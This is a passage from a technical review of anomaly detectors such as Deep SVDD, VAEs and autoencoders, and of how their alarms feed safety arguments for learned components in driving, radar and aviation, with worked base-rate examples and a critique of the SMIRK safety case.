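with $t = 1$. Apart from the minus sign, this is what an autoencoder computes when it copies its input, except that TCCM has no narrow code. Li and colleagues argue from an additional experiment that the network learns something other than reconstruction. But they also found that the choice of time hardly affects the results. The leading detector on tables in 2025 is therefore a close relative of the autoencoders, and its success suggests that a narrow code is not essential on such data.

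The size of the gap is uncertain. By the significance test that Škvára and colleagues used, with 45 detectors and 47 datasets, two detectors differ significantly only if their average ranks are more than nine places apart. A detector with an average rank of 14 would therefore not be significantly worse than TCCM.

TCCM's advantage in speed over the other leaders is clearer. On a census table with about 300,000 rows and 500 columns, it took 1.5 seconds to score the data, while the diffusion-based detector took more than 13 hours. Deep SVDD also needs only one pass through a network per example, so this is no argument against it. Li and colleagues criticise Deep SVDD instead for the restrictions that prevent collapse. (They wrongly list bounded activation functions among these.)

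A good rank on tabular data is weak evidence of good performance on images. Li and colleagues also trained TCCM on images of the digit 1, treating each pixel as a column, and it detected 7s with an AUROC of 0.76. Hojjati and Armanfard's VAE scored 0.999 with 1 as the normal digit and the other nine as anomalies. About a ninth of those anomalies are 7s, so even if they caused the whole 0.001 shortfall from a perfect score, the VAE's AUROC on 7s alone would be about 0.99. For Deep SVDD, which scored 0.996 overall, the same calculation gives at least 0.96.

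### A radar test of Deep SVDD

In *Support Vector Data Description for Radar Target Detection*, Pinsolle, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026) trained Deep SVDD on 5,000 simulated radar signals without a target and treated targets as anomalies. They set the threshold so that 1% of target-free signals would cause an alarm. Their comparison also included kernel SVDD and standard radar detectors, which estimate background statistics from nearby measurements.

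When the background was Gaussian, both Deep SVDD and kernel SVDD detected more targets than the standard adaptive detector. In a harder background, with receiver noise and reflections of varying strength from sea or forest, Deep SVDD outperformed the standard detector only for signals above about 11 decibels, or about 13 times the strength of the noise. It did better than kernel SVDD there, but had trouble detecting targets that hardly move relative to the background. Pinsolle and colleagues note that radars usually work at 10 to 15 decibels, so the improvement falls in a useful range.

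Each input in this test had only 16 complex numbers, and the training and test signals came from the same simulated background. A standard detector adapts to a new background by re-estimating it from 32 measurements, while Deep SVDD would need retraining. The test did not include a VAE or an AAE.

### On images with pretrained features

Many of the strongest image detectors now model features computed by a network pretrained on a large photo collection, rather than learning directly from pixels. The three flow-based detectors of this type that Abu Zaid and colleagues improved had average AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95 on MVTec AD, well above the autoencoders' 0.77 on wood. The comparison is rough because the detectors' scores are averages over many products, while the autoencoders' score is for a single product in shrunken images.

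The Coil-100 tests by Pidhorskyi and colleagues allow a closer comparison. Their AAE scored about 0.03 below the competitor that used pretrained features when one object was treated as normal, and about 0.08 below it when seven were. The seven-object case is closer to a monitor's task.

Features that a VAE learns from the normal data alone do not bring the same benefit. Škvára and colleagues also used a VAE's codes as input to a one-class SVM, and this combination ranked worse on average than the VAE's own score, at 4.9 compared with 3.1 on the "statistical" images and 6.6 compared with 3.8 on the "semantic" images. The advantage of pretrained features therefore seems to come from the additional photographs and labels used in pretraining.

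The three models could easily be run on such features instead of pixels. Deep SVDD could map a feature vector to a point near its centre, and an autoencoder could reconstruct the vector. This should help most with foreign classes, because a network that has learned to tell animals from vehicles keeps the information that separates them. None of the comparisons above tests the three models this way, so the size of any improvement is unknown. However, networks for recognising objects often learn to ignore changes in lighting and weather, so a detector that uses their features could miss the rain or darkness that makes a learned component fail.

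## What an alarm contributes to a safety argument

A safety argument that relies on a detector must show that the component rarely makes a dangerous error while no alarm sounds, and that when an alarm does sound, the system can respond safely in the time that remains. Most tests of detectors instead support the claim that unusual inputs score higher than normal ones. An alarm can correctly flag an unusual input and still be of no use. In the painted-line test, 36 of the attacks that the detectors flagged did not make the car crash.

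Which errors are dangerous depends on the system. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, consider an unmanned aircraft that taxis by camera. A network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers by that estimate. The safety goal is to stay on the runway, which they refine into a limit on the distance from the centreline and then into a requirement on the network's accuracy. For example, if the aircraft must stay within 3 m of the line and the controller keeps the estimated distance below 2 m, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1 m without breaching the limit.

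They then estimate the probability distribution of the network's error and how uncertain that distribution is. A regulator could use these estimates to help decide whether to approve the component, or the aircraft could use them to trigger a switch to a fallback. A detector supports the safety argument by signalling when an input may be too unusual for the estimates to apply.

### Evidence that links alarms to errors

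Engineers can test the first claim by measuring the component's errors separately on inputs with and without an alarm. Suppose a component processes a million frames, of which 1,000 are abnormal, and makes a dangerous error on 100 normal frames and 200 abnormal ones. The detector flags 95% of abnormal frames and 1% of normal ones. If alarms and errors are independent within each group, 109 errors occur without an alarm, 99 of them on normal frames. The detector flags almost two thirds of the errors, but would still miss the 99 on normal frames even if it caught every abnormal frame.

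More errors occur without an alarm if the detector misses the same frames that the component gets wrong. If the component gets all 50 missed abnormal frames wrong, 149 errors occur without an alarm. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases, so only a joint test of the detector and component can distinguish them.

*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a VAE as an independent way to judge whether to trust a component's output. The VAE is only partly independent when it learns from the same data as the component. If the training set includes foggy images with wrong distance labels, the component learns the wrong distances and the VAE learns that fog is normal.

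For the second claim, engineers have to compare the detection delay with the time the fallback needs. Cai and Koutsoukos measured delays of under a second in the braking test. The remaining time may be enough for an automatic brake but not for a driver who needs three seconds to look up and react.

The evidence also has to cover each foreseeable condition separately. If 95% of the test episodes are rainy and the rest are foggy, a detector that catches every rainy episode and no foggy one has a detection rate of 95%. The 2020 paper also uses its VAE to generate realistic test cases that reveal faults, which can help fill gaps between recorded conditions. These test cases are less likely to help with conditions that nobody has recorded, because the VAE learned only from the recordings.

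### How often an alarm is right

In the same million frames, the detector raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. An alarm multiplies the odds that a frame is abnormal by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate:

$$\frac{P(\text{abnormal} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{normal} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} \approx 0.095.$$

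An alarm is strong evidence that a frame is abnormal because it multiplies the odds by 95, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so only about 9% of alarms are correct. Catching all abnormal frames instead of 95% would leave that share at about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

A detector that catches 95% of abnormal inputs at a false positive rate of 1% is already extremely good. If normal and abnormal scores are normally distributed with equal spread, it needs an AUROC of about 0.9975. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85, as in the airport test, would catch about 20% at the same false positive rate, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

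The share of alarms that coincide with a dangerous error is smaller still, at 191 of 10,940, or less than 2%.

Combining evidence from many frames can reduce false alarms, but the same arithmetic then applies to whole drives. If one drive in 1,000 is abnormal and the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of normal drives, at most about 9% of the drives with an alarm are abnormal. A conformal guarantee limits how often normal inputs raise alarms, but not what fraction of alarms are false.

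### What to do after an alarm

The share of correct alarms determines which responses make sense. If the car in the example braked hard at every alarm, it would brake needlessly about 56 times for each time it braked for a dangerous error. This is worthwhile only if braking for the dangerous error prevents more than about 56 times the average harm from a needless stop, and a needless stop in fast traffic can kill someone.

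Handing control to the driver causes less harm per false alarm, but it needs more time, and a driver who gets many false alarms may stop reacting to them. Switching to a simpler controller that slows down and keeps a larger distance can tolerate the most false alarms, because each one causes only a short delay. That controller must not rely on the sensor or network whose output is in doubt. A system can also combine these responses, for example by slowing down on weak evidence and braking only when a second sensor confirms an obstacle.

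*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) tested an alternative to alarms on a real robot car in an unfamiliar building. The VAE's likelihoods for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably, so a threshold could not separate them well. The VAE also reconstructed most unfamiliar images as reasonable familiar ones, and using these reconstructions was more robust than deciding by likelihood. This approach suits a corridor with new wallpaper, but it is risky when the unfamiliar part of the image is an obstacle, because the reconstruction may leave it out.

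### A complete safety case with an autoencoder

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a learned component with an input check. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians on country roads. It runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the argument into six stages and requires 34 items of documentation and evidence.

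SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. The radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder copies that part of the image, and SMIRK rejects the detection if the mean squared error is above 0.004.
4. A set of rules removes physical impossibilities, such as flying pedestrians, and SMIRK brakes if the detection passes.

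The detector is a plain autoencoder with a code of 1,024 numbers, not a VAE or an AAE. Its alarm cancels the braking and leaves the driver in control, so a false alarm can stop SMIRK from braking for a pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues chose this design after a hazard analysis. A missed pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a harmless object, or "ghost braking", can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. This reasoning works for an assistance system with an attentive driver, but a driverless car could not rely on a driver to brake.

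The table shows the results on the verification images, which the developers had not used in training. A detection is false if its box overlaps too little with a real pedestrian or contains no pedestrian.

| Measure | Limit | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
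| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian network alone exceeds the limit on false detections, and the check brings them below it. But the check also increases the number of images with missed pedestrians within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Within 80 m, it removes 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one.

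Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the check, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

A more serious problem is that most of the correct detections the check rejected were of one type of pedestrian. The verification images show a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. Of the 2,762 correct detections that the check rejected, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. Each has about 30,700 images within 50 m, so the check makes SMIRK miss roughly 8% of the worker's images at that range. That is above the 7% limit that Borg and colleagues apply to all pedestrians together and to children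 separately. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

The autoencoder probably flags the worker as unusual because of his clothing. His images are out of distribution in the ordinary sense, but the pedestrian network had recognised him correctly. SMIRK also treats an object as permanently anomalous once the check has rejected it, so one rejected frame can cancel braking for that person altogether.

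In the complete system tests, the car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the worker, and avoided 23 collisions. It never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 other scenarios, even when Borg and colleagues reran each one with its parameters varied by up to 10%. If these 26 runs were independent, the true rate of ghost braking could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

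In the safety case, Borg and colleagues claim that the check monitors erroneous inputs sufficiently and that leaving control to the driver is an acceptable response. The tests support the first claim only for a narrow set of conditions. SMIRK's operating conditions are clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. The strange objects in the tests are simple geometric shapes, whereas a real country road has deer, bins and road signs. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator offers little variety in non-pedestrian objects.

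Two design decisions narrow the claim further. The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so Borg and colleagues disabled the check within 10 m. At first they also gave the autoencoder the whole image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small strange object hardly affected the reconstruction error. They then gave it only the part of the image around the detected object, which made the check better at rejecting shapes. A system that has to detect both fog and strange objects may need two checks.

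### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should predict whether the system will become unsafe. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the cart's movements became very unlikely under the training distribution but the pole stayed within its safe limits, so a detector of unusual movements would have raised a false alarm.

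The monitor predicts the system's next five states from its last five. For a small simulated car in a corridor, it then computes the safety margin by subtracting the required 0.3 m from the smallest predicted distance to a wall. If that distance is 0.9 m, the margin is 0.6 m. The monitor raises an alarm when the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error, which it sets from recent errors.

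The allowance adapts to new conditions. At each step $t$, the monitor chooses it so that a share $\delta_t$ of past errors would have exceeded it, and then updates this share:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest known error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. An excess lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger. Each step without an excess raises $\delta_t$ by 0.0005, so nine such steps cancel one excess. In the long run, errors therefore exceed the allowance in one step out of ten, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

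This guarantee does not need exchangeable data, but it is weak over short periods. Over $T$ steps, the share of excesses can reach $0.1 + 21/T$, which is about 20% for the small car's longest runs of 200 steps. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so the excesses can cluster at the most dangerous moments. In the experiments, the measured rates dropped suddenly in places hard to drive through, such as sharp corners.

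The monitor can also fine-tune new prediction networks on cases it predicted badly. The table compares the versions in two altered settings. In the first, the small car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings. In the second, a simulated race car met up to five other vehicles instead of one. Recall here is the share of safety violations, rather than anomalies, that the monitor predicted.

| Setting | Version | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps, at most 5) |
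|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Prediction only | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| Missing readings | With allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| Missing readings | With allowance and fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Five other vehicles | Prediction only | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| Five other vehicles | With allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | With allowance and fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

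A precision of 0.59 is far better than the 9% in the base-rate example, but the two are hard to compare because collisions were much more common in these simulations than on real roads. The high recall with missing readings depends on fine-tuning, which requires data from the altered setting. The version without fine-tuning, which missed 44% of violations, is a better guide to performance when a car first loses its readings.

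Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the map, the obstacles and the car's own state without error. In many systems, a learned component has to supply that information. If the distance network in the braking test outputs 60 m when the real distance is 40 m, a monitor that relies on it will compute a comfortable margin and raise no alarm. A detector on the camera image could catch this error by checking whether the estimate is trustworthy. The safety monitor does not replace that check, because it only predicts whether the estimated situation is dangerous.

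### Formal bounds on detection errors

Conformal methods limit only false alarms. In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) try to give a VAE-based detector a guarantee about unfamiliar inputs. Under a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the detector's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. They set limits on the VAE's latent features, draw samples from the latent distribution and count how often the samples violate these limits. They check the resulting bound on data from CARLA.

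The simplest case of a PAC bound shows how much testing such a guarantee requires. If a detector makes no errors on $n$ independent samples, its error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ when

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta.$$

For 95% confidence, a 1% bound requires 299 samples and a 0.1% bound requires 2,995. Both sample sizes are easy to reach in a simulator.

Choosing the samples is difficult because a bound of this type applies only to the distribution that produced them, and unfamiliar inputs have no single distribution. Testing a detector on 2,995 foggy images gives a bound for similar fog, but not for snow or paint on the road. In a safety argument, a formal bound can therefore make the evidence for a listed condition precise, but engineers still have to argue that the list of conditions is adequate.

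### What standards ask for

The established automotive standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions. A network that misjudges an unfamiliar image has not malfunctioned in that sense, because it has correctly computed its output from its weights. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". As Borg and colleagues summarised it in 2022, when it was still a candidate standard, developers must identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and modify the system if the risk is unacceptable. They then test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk.

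An input check can be one of those modifications. Borg and colleagues note that the standard sets high-level requirements, and each organisation decides how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A good AUROC would not be enough, because the process ends with a judgement about the remaining risk of harm.

Civil aircraft components have to meet prescribed minimum performance standards. Asaadi and colleagues note that for new uses without settled regulations, such as flying drones beyond the operator's sight, safety cases have convinced regulators. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that learned components fit existing certification practice poorly, partly because their behaviour comes from data. This white paper was written by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, and has no regulatory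 force. It lists seven main challenges, including probabilistic assessment, robustness and data quality.

ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, and an attacker can target the detector as well as the component, so a safety argument needs separate evidence about security.
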